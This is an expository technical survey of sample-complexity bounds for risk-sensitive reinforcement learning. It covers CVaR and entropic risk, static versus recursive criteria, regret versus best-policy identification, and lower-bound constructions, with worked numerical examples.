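# Sample complexity of learning risk-sensitive policies: regret and identification bounds

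## The setting: decision processes, risk measures and two ways of sampling

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. The usual goal is a high average total reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a risk measure, a rule that summarizes an uncertain total reward as a single number, reflecting its spread or worst outcomes as well as its mean. The sample complexity is the number of observations the program needs to return a near-optimal way of acting.

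Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, motivate the change of goal with two lotteries. One pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, and the other pays 50 for certain. Both have a mean of 50, but most people choose the certain 50. A criterion that depends only on the mean cannot explain this.

### Decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the process is in one of S states, the learner picks one of A actions and receives a reward, and the process moves at random to a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and action (in some versions also on the step number), but not on earlier states or actions. The learner does not know these probabilities, and sample complexity measures how many samples it needs to estimate them. Most of the theory assumes that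 rewards are fixed numbers between 0 and 1, so only the transitions are random.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number, a stationary policy only on the current state, and a history-dependent policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. The return is the total reward a policy collects, and it is random. In the episodic form, a run lasts H steps and the return is r₁ + … + r_H. In the discounted form, the run never ends and the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ below 1. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ). This bound is called the effective horizon, and it is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

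Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz reproduce a three-state example from Jaquette (1976) in which the learner has a choice only in state 1. The risky action gives no immediate reward and leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. The safe action gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to state 2 with probability 0.9 and to state 3 with probability 0.1. State 2 gives a reward of 0, state 3 gives a reward of 8, and both lead back to state 1. Over a two-step episode, the risky action returns 0 or 8, with mean 4, and the safe action returns 1 or 9, with mean 1.8. With discounting at γ = 1/2, the reward of 8 is worth 4, and the means become 2 and 1.4. A learner that maximises the mean takes the risky action with or without discounting.

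### Risk measures

The conditional value at risk at level τ, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. As a formula,

CVaR_τ(X) = max over b of { b − (1/τ) E[(b − X)⁺] },

where (b − X)⁺ is the shortfall of the return X below b, and zero if there is none. The number b has a concrete meaning. Raising it slightly adds that amount to the first term and subtracts the same amount times P(X < b)/τ through the second, so a higher b pays off until the probability of a return below b reaches τ. The best b is therefore the τ-quantile, the level that separates the worst fraction τ of outcomes from the rest.

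Suppose a return is 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, and let τ = 0.2. The worst fifth of outcomes is half zeros and half ones, so the CVaR should be 0.5. In the formula, for b between 0 and 1 the shortfall equals b with probability 0.1, so the expression is b − 5 × 0.1b = 0.5b. It rises to 0.5 at b = 1 and falls beyond that. Averaging all outcomes at or below the quantile would give 0.9 instead, because the quantile is 1 and every outcome is included. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) uses this shortcut only for returns with a continuous distribution, which its sharpest guarantee also requires.

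CVaR equals the mean return at τ = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as τ goes to 0. In Jaquette's two-step episode, the safe action has a CVaR of 1 for every τ up to 0.9. The risky action has a CVaR above 1 only when τ exceeds 4/7, so a learner with a smaller τ chooses the safe action.

CVaR is also the lowest mean that one can reach by reweighting the outcomes, multiplying the probability of each by at most 1/τ. In the example above, this raises the probability of the zero outcome from 0.1 to 0.5. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) uses this description in its proofs. It helps show where extra data will be needed, since an error in the estimated probability of a bad outcome can grow by a factor of up to 1/τ in the CVaR estimate.

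Entropic risk applies an exponential to the return:

Ent_β(X) = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)].

The measure is risk-averse for negative β and risk-seeking for positive β. For small β it is close to E[X] + (β/2) Var(X), so risk aversion lowers the value in proportion to the variance, and as β → 0 the measure tends to the mean. The return in the CVaR example, with mean 0.9, has an entropic value of 0.84 at β = −1, 0.23 at β = −10 and 0.99 at β = 10. Howard and Matheson introduced the criterion into decision processes in 1972. Many papers put a minus sign in front of β, so a positive parameter in those papers means risk aversion.

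Exponential weighting means that a very rare failure can dominate the value of a long run. At β = −1, for example, a return of 0 carries about 22,000 times the weight of a return of 10.

Both measures belong to one family, the optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs), which Ben-Tal and Teboulle introduced in 2007:

OCE_u(X) = max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }.

Here u is a nondecreasing, concave utility function with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at 0 (if u has a kink at 0, 1 must lie between the slopes on the two sides). Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz interpret the formula as a consumption decision in which someone who expects an uncertain income X spends b now and values the remainder with u. The choice of u determines the risk measure, as the table shows for the same return, which is 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise.

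| Risk measure | Utility u(t) | Value of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 0.9 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.2 | −(1/τ) max(−t, 0) | 0.5 |
| Entropic risk, β = −1 | (exp(βt) − 1)/β | 0.84 |
| Mean minus c times variance, c = 1 | t − ct² up to t = 1/(2c), constant after that | 0.81 |

For entropic risk, the best b is the entropic value itself, which solves E[exp(β(X − b))] = 1. The variance row is exact only if the return never exceeds its mean by more than 1/(2c). Risk-seeking entropic risk is not an OCE, because its utility is convex and its value can exceed the mean, which an OCE never does.

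CVaR and entropic risk belong to the same family but differ in ways that affect learning. Doubling a return doubles its CVaR but not its entropic value. Entropic risk is therefore not a "coherent" risk measure, and Mortensen and Talebi (2026) point out in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* that learning results for coherent measures do not carry over to it. The largest slope of u on the interval from −H to H is also different. It is 1/τ for CVaR and e^{|β|H} for risk-averse entropic risk, according to Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. Learning bounds typically include extra factors that are powers of 1/τ for CVaR and exponential in |β|H for entropic risk.

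### Static and recursive risk

A process that unfolds over many steps leaves open when to apply the risk measure. Static risk applies it once, to the total return. Recursive risk, also called iterated, nested or dynamic risk, applies it at every step to the value of what follows. Writing ρ for the risk measure and V for the optimal value, the recursive version works backwards through the equation

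V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ ρ(V(s′)) },

where s′ is the random next state and γ = 1 in the episodic form. With the mean in place of ρ this is the ordinary Bellman equation, and the two versions agree, because the average of conditional averages is the overall average.

For CVaR, the static and recursive values differ. Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, gives the example of a traveller whose road takes 10 minutes in normal traffic, which has probability 0.9, and between 20 and 80 minutes, uniformly distributed, in busy traffic. Long times are bad here, so the 50% CVaR is the mean of the longest half of the travel times. Over the whole distribution, that half consists of all the busy mornings, with probability 0.1 and mean 50, and normal mornings with probability 0.4, so the static CVaR is (0.1 × 50 + 0.4 ×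 10)/0.5 = 18. The recursive calculation first finds the CVaR for each traffic condition, which is 10 if traffic is normal and 65 if it is busy, since the longer half of the busy times runs from 50 to 80. It then takes the CVaR of these two values, which is (0.1 × 65 + 0.4 × 10)/0.5 = 21. The static and recursive problems are therefore not equivalent for OCEs in general, even without discounting, although Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz remark that they are equivalent in that case.

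It is true of entropic risk. Suppose that the first step pays r₁ and leads to a state s, and that X is the sum of the later rewards. The recursive value is

(1/β) log E[ exp( β( r₁ + (1/β) log E[exp(βX) | s] ) ) ].

The outer exponential turns the sum into a product and cancels the inner logarithm, which leaves E[exp(βr₁) · E[exp(βX) | s]]. This equals E[exp(β(r₁ + X))] by the law of total expectation, which is the quantity inside the static measure. Repeating the step extends the result to any number of periods.

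The cancellation fails under discounting. One step ahead, the recursive formula contributes γ Ent_β(X), whereas the static formula contributes Ent_β(γX), which equals γ Ent_{γβ}(X). The static measure's risk parameter therefore shrinks to γβ after one step, γ²β after two, and so on towards zero, while the recursive measure's stays at β. In Jaquette's example with β = −1 and γ = 1/2, the process returns to state 1 every second step, so the static risk parameter there is −1, then −1/4, then −1/16 and so on. The safe action is better at −1 and the risky action is better from −1/4 onwards, so the optimal static policy takes the safe action on the first visit to state 1 and the risky action on every later visit. The optimal recursive policy takes the safe action on every visit.

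A person who follows the static policy and solves the problem again on returning to state 1 would want to play safe again, contrary to the original plan. Economists call this time inconsistency. Osogami gives a starker example, in which no new information arrives between the two evaluations. A payment of $1,000 is due in one year with probability 0.3, and another of $2,000 is due in two years with probability 0.1. With a yearly discount of 0.92 and β = −0.001 (counting costs as negative rewards), the two-year payment looks cheaper today (367 against 373). Just before the first year is up, it looks more expensive (about 425 against 415).

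Static CVaR can be inconsistent over time even without discounting. Suppose Osogami's traveller also has a second road that takes exactly 9 minutes in normal traffic and 60 in busy traffic. Once the traffic is known, the second road is better either way, with 9 against 10 in normal traffic and 60 against 65 in busy traffic. The evening before, however, its static CVaR is 19.2 against 18 for the first road, so the traveller picks the first. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes this pattern in general, along with the nested form that removes it. In the example, the nested form gives the second road 19.2 and the first road 21, so the traveller prefers the second road from the start. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) recounts a result that a time-consistent risk measure must be an iteration of static ones, so nesting is the only remedy.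 Undiscounted entropic risk is time-consistent because it equals its own iteration, and *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that some single policy is therefore optimal for every subproblem.

Consistency also simplifies computation. Under recursive risk, the Bellman equation yields an optimal policy that is Markov, and stationary if the discounted process does not change over time. Under static CVaR, the best action can depend on the rewards collected so far, so planners must add one number, the budget, to the state to recover a Markov policy. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) extends this construction to all OCEs.

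The argument for static risk is that people can understand the number. A static CVaR at τ = 0.05 is the mean result of the worst 5% of runs, and a hospital or a pension fund can decide whether that is acceptable. Recursive CVaR has no such interpretation, and the thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) adds that it can be much more conservative. When CVaR is described as a reweighting of probabilities, the static version multiplies the probability of a whole run by at most 1/τ, but the recursive version can apply that factor at each transition. At τ = 0.2, five transitions can multiply a run's probability by up to 3,125.

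Whether that caution is desirable depends on the application. In *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) observe that a static criterion may let the learner enter dangerous states as long as the risk of the entire run stays under control, which may be unacceptable in a safety-critical system. They add that the recursive criterion discourages entry at every step but can make the learner too cautious elsewhere. They treat the two as separate modelling choices. A sample complexity bound for one is not a bound for the other, except under undiscounted entropic risk.

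### Two ways of sampling

The amount of data needed also depends on how the learner obtains it. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, describe the two standard models. With a generative model, the learner picks any state and action, and a simulator returns a randomly drawn next state. In the online model, which they also call the forward model, the learner plays whole episodes from the start state and sees only the states its actions lead to.

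The simulator removes the problem of exploration, which is reaching informative states. If the best policy for reaching some state succeeds once in a thousand episodes, an online learner needs about a thousand episodes for one observation there, while a simulator provides it in one call. Mortensen and Talebi choose the simulator for this reason, to isolate the difficulty that comes from the risk measure. Events that are rare at a given state remain rare under the simulator. A transition to disaster with probability 0.001 still takes about a thousand calls to observe once, and a risk-averse criterion weights rare disasters most heavily.

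The typical simulator algorithm draws N next states for each state-action pair (NSA calls in total), builds an estimated process from the frequencies, and plans in that process. Online algorithms must also decide which states to visit. Researchers judge them either by regret, the loss summed over all episodes, or by identification, the quality of the policy returned at the end.

### Risk-neutral benchmarks and the scale of rewards

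Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the mean as its criterion, supplies the rates against which to compare the risk-sensitive ones. With a simulator and discounting, the number of calls needed for a policy within ε of optimal is, up to constants and logarithms,

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²).

Azar, Munos and Kappen reached this rate in 2013 for a limited range of ε and proved that value estimation cannot do better; later work covered the full range. The third power of the horizon comes from how estimation errors accumulate. Write h for the effective horizon, and suppose that each pair of state and action has N samples. The estimation error at step t is then about σ_t/√N, where σ_t is the standard deviation of the next state's value. Over h steps the errors add up to at most √(h Σσ_t²/N). Because the value is a mean of summed rewards, the variances σ_t² add up to the variance of the return, which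 is at most h². The total error is therefore about √(h³/N), and N = h³/ε² samples per pair suffice. Bounding each σ_t by h instead would give h⁴. Mortensen and Talebi stress that the argument does not carry over to entropic risk, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about risk-sensitive objectives in general. An extra power of the horizon in a risk-sensitive bound may therefore reflect a missing proof technique rather than a harder problem.

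The benchmark for online learning in episodes of H steps is SAH³/ε² episodes, a rate that Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, credits to Zhang and colleagues. Essakine and Vernade recover this rate as the limit of their entropic lower bound when β goes to 0. In their formula, two factors of H come from the return, which can be as large as H. The third appears because the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so the learner must estimate SAH distributions instead of SA.

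The two benchmarks are in different units. With 10 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10 in either sense and ε = 1, the simulator formula gives 40,000 calls, while the episodic formula gives 40,000 episodes, or 400,000 transitions. The tenfold gap comes from the step-dependent probabilities.

Rates in H also depend on the scale of the rewards. Essakine and Vernade let each reward lie between 0 and 1, so returns go up to H. In their paper on static CVaR, Wang and colleagues scale the whole return to lie between 0 and 1, and their regret bounds contain no H. An accuracy of ε for returns between 0 and 1 corresponds to an accuracy of Hε when each reward lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of SAH³/ε² on the second scale becomes SAH/ε² on the first. This conversion is enough for CVaR, which scales in proportion to the return. Entropic risk needs a second correction, because dividing the return by H multiplies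 the risk parameter by H. For example, β = −0.5 for episodes of 20 steps with rewards up to 1 becomes β = −10 for returns up to 1. A factor of e^{|β|H} in one paper and e^{|β|} in another can therefore describe the same growth.

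## Regret and best-policy identification

Regret adds up what a learner loses while it is still learning. Suppose it plays policy π_k in episode k, and write R(π) for the random return of a policy π and ρ for the risk measure. The regret over K episodes is

Reg(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ ρ* − ρ(R(π_k)) ],

where ρ* is the highest risk value that any policy attains. With CVaR as ρ, this is the regret that Wang and colleagues study. Each term depends on the distribution of the policy's return and not on the return the learner happened to receive, so a lucky episode under a bad policy still adds to the regret. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to K. Most guarantees have the form C√K, where C depends on S, A, H and the risk parameter. Because the policies depend on random data, the regret is itself random, and theorems bound either its mean or its size with probability at least 1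 − δ.

Best-policy identification ignores the losses along the way. Essakine and Vernade describe an identification algorithm as three rules. A sampling rule chooses the next policy from the data so far, a stopping rule decides after each episode whether to end, and a last rule returns a policy π̂. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-correct, or (ε, δ)-PAC (for "probably approximately correct"), if for every decision process in the class

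P( ρ* − ρ(R(π̂)) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Its sample complexity is the number of episodes it plays before stopping.

A learner with a simulator does not play episodes, so regret does not apply. Mortensen and Talebi distinguish two tasks in this setting. In value learning, the algorithm must estimate Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, to within ε for every state and action at once. In policy learning, it must return a policy whose value is within ε of optimal from every state, whereas an online learner has to do well only from the start state.

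An estimate of Q* also yields a policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. If the estimate is accurate to within ε, each choice can lose up to 2ε, because the estimate may be ε too high for the chosen action and ε too low for the best one. Over a discounted run, these losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This also holds for recursive entropic risk, since lowering every next-state value by at most x lowers the entropic value by at most x. Guaranteeing an ε-optimal policy this way requires values accurate to ε(1 − γ)/2, which multiplies a sample size proportional to 1/ε² by 4/(1 − γ)². Mortensen and Talebi's upper bound for policy learning is larger than their bound for value learning by a factor of min(S, 1/(1 − γ)²), but their lower bounds for the two tasks have the same rate, so policy learning may be no harder.

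### When each criterion matters

Regret is the natural criterion when learning episodes have real consequences, as when each episode is the treatment of a patient. Identification suits a learner that trains in a test environment and is judged only after deployment. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, write that such a learner is free to make mistakes and can therefore explore more vigorously.

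Risk aversion does not determine whether to minimize regret or identify the best policy. In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) motivate CVaR with a patient who will have a knee replaced once or twice and cares about the spread of outcomes of a single operation. Yet their algorithm aims to find a good CVaR policy from little experience. They distinguish this goal from safe exploration, which avoids very poor outcomes during learning, and recommend their method where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

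Wang and colleagues call identification the easier task and say that low CVaR regret guarantees safe exploration, but the guarantee covers only the total loss over all episodes. Take returns between 0 and 1, C = 10 and K = 10,000, so regret is at most 1,000. The learner may lose 0.1 in every episode, or play the worst possible policy in 1,000 episodes and an optimal one in the rest. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) make this objection in *Unifying PAC and Regret* with a medical example, in which regret does not distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects.

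### From low regret to a good policy

A learner with low regret must have played mostly good policies, but it does not know which ones they were. The simplest remedy is to return one of the K policies at random. If J is uniform on 1, …, K, the expected gap of π_J is the average gap,

E[ ρ* − ρ(R(π_J)) ] = E[Reg(K)]/K ≤ C/√K,

which is at most ε once K ≥ C²/ε². For the mean return, the best possible C is of order √(H³SA), and the conversion gives H³SA/ε² episodes, the same as the benchmark for identification.

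So far the guarantee holds only on average over the draw. Since the gap is never negative, Markov's inequality turns it into a statement about probability:

P( gap of π_J > ε ) ≤ (C/√K)/ε.

The right-hand side is at most δ when K ≥ C²/(ε²δ²). Ménard and colleagues contrast this 1/δ² dependence with the log(1/δ) dependence of direct methods. At δ = 0.01, 1/δ² is 10,000 and log(1/δ) is about 4.6.

Running the learner several times removes most of the excess. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, give a full proof for the mean return, following a method of Kaufmann and colleagues:

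1. Run the regret algorithm m = ⌈log₂(2/δ)⌉ times independently, each time for enough episodes to bring the average gap down to ε/6, and draw one policy at random from each run.
2. By Markov's inequality, each drawn policy is within ε/3 of optimal with probability at least 1/2. All m of them miss with probability at most 2^(−m) ≤ δ/2.
3. Play each of the m candidates for a further batch of episodes, long enough to estimate every value to within ε/3 with probability 1 − δ/2, and return the one with the highest estimate.

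The best candidate's gap is at most ε/3, and errors in comparing candidates add at most 2ε/3. Reaching an average gap of ε/6 takes 36C²/ε² episodes, so the m runs in step 1 take 36mC²/ε² in total. The table compares this total with the number of episodes for a single random draw, in units of C²/ε² and excluding the evaluation episodes in step 3.

| δ | One random draw, 1/δ² | Repeated runs, 36m |
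|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 180 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 216 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 288 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 396 |

Zamir and colleagues combine this procedure with an algorithm whose expected regret is of order √(H³SAK) for large K, with no logarithmic factors. This gives the first identification guarantee for the mean return that matches the lower bound H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² up to a constant, when ε is small and δ is not exponentially small in SAH.

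The same steps work for a risk measure if the learner can estimate a fixed policy's risk value from its episodes. For CVaR with returns between 0 and 1, the shortfall below the τ-quantile has variance at most τ, so the estimate from M episodes has error about 1/√(τM), and each candidate needs about 1/(τε²) episodes. For entropic risk, a similar calculation gives at most about e^{|β|H}/(4β²ε²) episodes per candidate.

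However, repetition does not improve the quadratic dependence on the constant C. Essakine and Vernade observe that C grows like e^{|β|H} in the best regret bounds for entropic risk, so the conversion needs a number of episodes that grows like e^{2|β|H}. They avoid the square with a direct identification algorithm, which stops when a computed upper bound on the gap is small enough.

### Why the policy must be drawn only once

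When the objective is the mean return, a high-probability regret bound gives a bound on the gap of the returned policy without Markov's inequality or repeated runs. The learner returns a mixture that draws a policy uniformly from π_1, …, π_K at the start of each future episode. The mixture's mean return is the average of the K policies' mean returns, so its gap is exactly Reg(K)/K. If the regret is at most C√K with probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most C/√K with the same probability.

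This shortcut fails for CVaR. Let τ = 0.5 and suppose there are only two policies. Policy A always returns 0.5, so its CVaR is 0.5. Policy B returns 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The worst half of B's outcomes consists of zeros and ones, each with probability 0.25, so its CVaR is also 0.5. Both policies are optimal, and a learner that plays any sequence of A and B has zero regret.

Now flip a fair coin before each episode to choose between them. The return is 0 with probability 0.125, 0.5 with probability 0.5, and 1 with probability 0.375. The worst half consists of all the zeros and a probability of 0.375 of the return 0.5, so

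CVaR = (0.125 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.375.

The mixture falls short of the optimum by 0.125, and more episodes do not reduce this gap because the regret was zero from the start.

The loss follows from the formula for CVaR as a maximum over b. For any fixed b, the expression b − (1/τ)E[(b − X)⁺] for the mixture is the average of the expressions for A and B. But A's expression is largest at b = 0.5 and B's at b = 1, and the mixture must use a single b. At b = 0.5, A's expression is 0.5 and B's is 0.25, which averages to 0.375. At b = 1, A's is 0 and B's is 0.5, which averages to 0.25. Tselishchev (2019) proves in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* that, in general, the CVaR of a mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the CVaRs, and that the two are equal when the τ-quantiles coincide.

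If the learner flips the coin once and keeps the chosen policy, that policy has a CVaR of 0.5 whichever way the coin lands. Before the flip, the return of any one later episode has the same distribution under both schemes. The schemes differ under the definition of identification, which applies the risk measure to the return of the policy the learner outputs and accounts for the randomness of the choice through δ.

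Wang and colleagues remark that low-regret methods give PAC guarantees for CVaR "by taking the uniform mixture of policies". This is correct if it means drawing one policy uniformly from those played and keeping it for every episode, then applying Markov's inequality or repeating the runs, but false if it means drawing a new policy in each episode.

Under entropic risk, a fresh draw from a set of exactly optimal policies loses no value. The expectation E[exp(βX)] for a mixture is the average of the expectations for its components. If each component has entropic value V*, each expectation equals exp(βV*), so their average does too and the mixture also has value V*. This property is known in decision theory as betweenness. Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2014) show in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* that the convex risk measures that have it are generalised shortfall measures. These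 are defined by equations such as E[exp(β(X − b))] = 1, whose solution b is the entropic value.

The entropic value of the mixture lies between the lowest and highest values of its policies, so if every policy is within ε of optimal, the mixture is too. When β is negative, however, a few bad policies can lower the mixture's value far below the average. Suppose 1% of the policies have entropic value 0 and the rest have value 1. At β = −10 the mixture has value −0.1 × log(0.01 + 0.99e^{−10}) ≈ 0.46, although the average value is 0.99. A single policy drawn from the mixture has value 1 with probability 0.99.

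### From a good policy to low regret

The reverse conversion is weaker, because an identification algorithm may play very bad policies while it gathers data. The standard construction is explore-then-commit, in which the learner runs an identification algorithm and then plays the returned policy for the remaining episodes. With returns between 0 and 1, exploration costs at most 1 per episode. If identification takes C²/ε² episodes and succeeds, then

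Reg(K) ≤ C²/ε² + Kε.

The right-hand side is smallest at ε = (2C²/K)^{1/3}, where it is about 1.9 (CK)^{2/3}. For C = 10 and K = 1,000,000, the learner explores for about 29,000 episodes and the bound is about 88,000, whereas a regret of C√K would be 10,000. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (2020) contains the same calculation for discounted processes, which also gives the power 2/3.

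Dann and colleagues prove that a related PAC guarantee cannot be converted into a regret bound without loss. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner that never stops plays policies with a gap above ε in at most a stated number of episodes. Even if this number is proportional to 1/ε², the best regret bound that follows is of order K^{2/3}, and it holds only when the number of episodes K is matched to ε. For larger K, the regret can be εK/2, because the criterion allows a gap of ε/2 in every episode.

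Their remedy is uniform-PAC. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a gap above ε must stay below a bound N(ε) for all ε at the same time. Steier writes the resulting regret bound as an integral. Each gap is the length of the interval of ε values below it, so the sum of the gaps is the integral over ε of the number of episodes whose gap exceeds ε. That number is at most K and at most N(ε). With N(ε) = C²/ε² and gaps no larger than 1,

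Reg(K) ≤ ∫₀¹ min{K, C²/ε²} dε = 2C√K − C²,

for K ≥ C². The two halves of the calculation meet at ε = C/√K. Only the gaps enter, so the argument holds for any risk measure.

A uniform-PAC guarantee also reduces the number of episodes needed for identification. At most C²/ε² of the K episodes have a gap above ε, so choosing one of the K policies uniformly at random gives a gap above ε with probability at most C²/(ε²K). Keeping this probability at or below δ takes C²/(ε²δ) episodes, which scales with 1/δ instead of the 1/δ² obtained from a √K regret bound.

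Standard regret algorithms do not meet the criterion because their bonuses contain a factor √(log K), which grows with the number of episodes K and makes the algorithms retry every action indefinitely. Dann and colleagues replace it with a factor that grows like √(log log n), where n is the number of visits to the state and action. For the mean return and small ε, their algorithm's N(ε) is of order SAH⁴/ε² up to logarithms, a factor of H above the benchmark.

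### Risk measures applied to the regret

CVaR regret, as defined above, applies the risk measure to the return within each episode and then adds up the gaps. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, apply CVaR to the regret itself. They draw the decision process from a prior distribution, run the learner for K episodes, and compute the ordinary regret in mean return. They then average the largest fraction τ of these regrets, over randomness that includes the draw of the process.

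A learner can have zero regret under one criterion and linear regret under the other. In the example above, policy A has a mean return of 0.5 and policy B has 0.75. A learner that always plays A has zero CVaR regret at τ = 0.5, but its ordinary regret is 0.25 per episode in every run, so the CVaR of its regret is 0.25K.

The dependence on τ is also milder than in regret bounds for the CVaR of returns, which grow with a power of 1/τ. Bongole and colleagues use a known algorithm whose regret is at most B_δ with probability 1 − δ on every process, and therefore under every prior. Since the regret never exceeds KH, its average over the worst fraction τ is at most B_δ + KHδ/τ. Choosing δ = τ/(KH) makes the last term 1, and B_δ depends on δ only through logarithms. For transitions that do not change from step to step, the leading term is of order H√(SAK) log(1/τ), up to other logarithms. The lower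 bound, from a three-state example, is of order H√(AK log(1/τ)) for τ below 1/4. With three states, the bounds differ by a factor of √(log(1/τ)), apart from logarithms that do not involve τ.

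## Lower bounds: how much data any learner needs

A lower bound gives a number of samples, or an amount of regret, that no learner can stay below on every problem in a class. An upper bound on sample complexity describes one algorithm, so a better algorithm might need less data. Where the two bounds have the same rate, better algorithms can improve only constants and logarithmic factors.

### Telling two problems apart

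The standard proof of a lower bound picks two problems that produce nearly the same data but have different best policies. To do well on both, a learner has to find out which one it faces, and the more similar the data, the more samples this takes.

Suppose a learner chooses between a safe action, which always pays 0.55, and an uncertain action, which pays 1 or 0. In problem 1 the uncertain action pays 1 with probability 0.5, and in problem 2 with probability 0.6. The safe action's mean payoff is 0.05 higher than the uncertain action's in problem 1 and 0.05 lower in problem 2. A learner that must return an action with a mean less than 0.05 from optimal therefore has to tell the two problems apart, which it can do only by sampling the uncertain action.

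The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures that evidence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P, Q) = Σ_x P(x) log( P(x)/Q(x) ),

the average amount by which one observation from P favours P over Q on the log-likelihood scale. Independent observations add up, so n of them carry n · KL(P, Q). For a reward that is 1 with probability p or p + Δ, and 0 otherwise, the divergence is about Δ²/(2p(1 − p)) when Δ is small. In the example this is 0.02, so the learner needs about 50 observations per unit of divergence. After 50 observations, the expected numbers of successes in the two problems, 25 and 30, are about 1.4 standard deviations apart.

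An inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber turns the divergence into a sample size. Whatever rule the learner uses, its error probabilities on the two problems add up to at least ½ exp(−n · KL(P, Q)). If both are at most δ, then

n ≥ log(1/(4δ)) / KL(P, Q),

which is about 80 observations for δ = 0.05.

The regret proof makes the two problems more similar as K grows. If Δ is about 1/√K, the total divergence between them over K episodes is only about one, so the learner still has a substantial chance of confusing them at the end. On at least one of the problems, it loses about 1/√K per episode, for a total regret of order √K.

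A lower bound concerns the worst problem in a class, which can differ between algorithms. For example, an algorithm that always returns the safe action needs no data in problem 1 and fails in problem 2. The bound does not imply that typical problems are hard. If the two success probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9, a majority vote over three observations would be right with probability 0.97.

Researchers have used the same method for iterated CVaR, for recursive OCEs and for reward-free exploration, in which the learner collects data before it is given the reward function.

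### Static CVaR

For CVaR, Wang and colleagues use two reward distributions. The reward is 1 with probability 1 − τ in the first and 1 − τ + Δ in the second, and 0 otherwise. In the first, the worst fraction τ of outcomes is all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. In the second, that fraction includes ones with total probability Δ, so the CVaR is Δ/τ. The divergence between the two distributions is only of order Δ²/τ.

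With τ = 0.05 and success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.955, the CVaRs are 0 and 0.1, so a safe action that pays 0.05 recreates the choice in the first example. The approximation above gives a divergence of 0.00026, or about 3,800 observations per unit of divergence (about 3,600 without the approximation), compared with 50 for the mean. In 3,800 episodes the learner can expect 190 failures in one problem and 171 in the other. At δ = 0.05 it needs about 5,900 observations instead of 80.

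With Δ = τε, the divergence is of order τε², so a learner needs about 1/(τε²) observations to reach accuracy ε, as many as it needs to estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy.

For τ up to 1/2, a failure probability of exactly τ is the hardest case. If failures have probability q ≤ τ, telling apart two CVaRs that differ by ε takes

2q(1 − q) / (τ²ε²)

observations per unit of divergence. At τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 this is 3,800 for q = 0.05 and about 800 for q = 0.01. If both failure probabilities exceed τ, both CVaRs are 0 and the learner has nothing to distinguish.

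The argument extends from one uncertain action to A of them. Researchers call a problem with a single state and a single step a multi-armed bandit, and Wang and colleagues adapt a standard bandit proof:

1. In the base problem, one action succeeds with probability 1 − τ + Δ and the others with probability 1 − τ.
2. Over K episodes, the learner tries at least one of the other A − 1 actions no more than K/(A − 1) times on average.
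3. The second problem raises that action's success probability to 1 − τ + 2Δ, which makes it the best.
4. The learner cannot reliably detect the change if KΔ²/((A − 1)τ) is about 1, which allows Δ = √(τ(A − 1)/K).

A loss of Δ/τ in a constant fraction of the episodes then gives a regret of order √(AK/τ). The theorem, for τ below 1/2, is

E[Reg(K)] ≥ (1/(24e)) √((A − 1)K/τ).

With 11 actions, τ = 0.05 and 100,000 episodes, the right-hand side is about 69, while the largest possible regret is 100,000. The theorem establishes how regret grows, but its constant is too small to predict an actual algorithm's regret. The argument also requires Δ < τ, and hence K at least of order A/τ. The condition in the theorem, K ≥ √((A − 1)/(8τ)), is too weak when A/τ is very large, because the bound would then exceed K.

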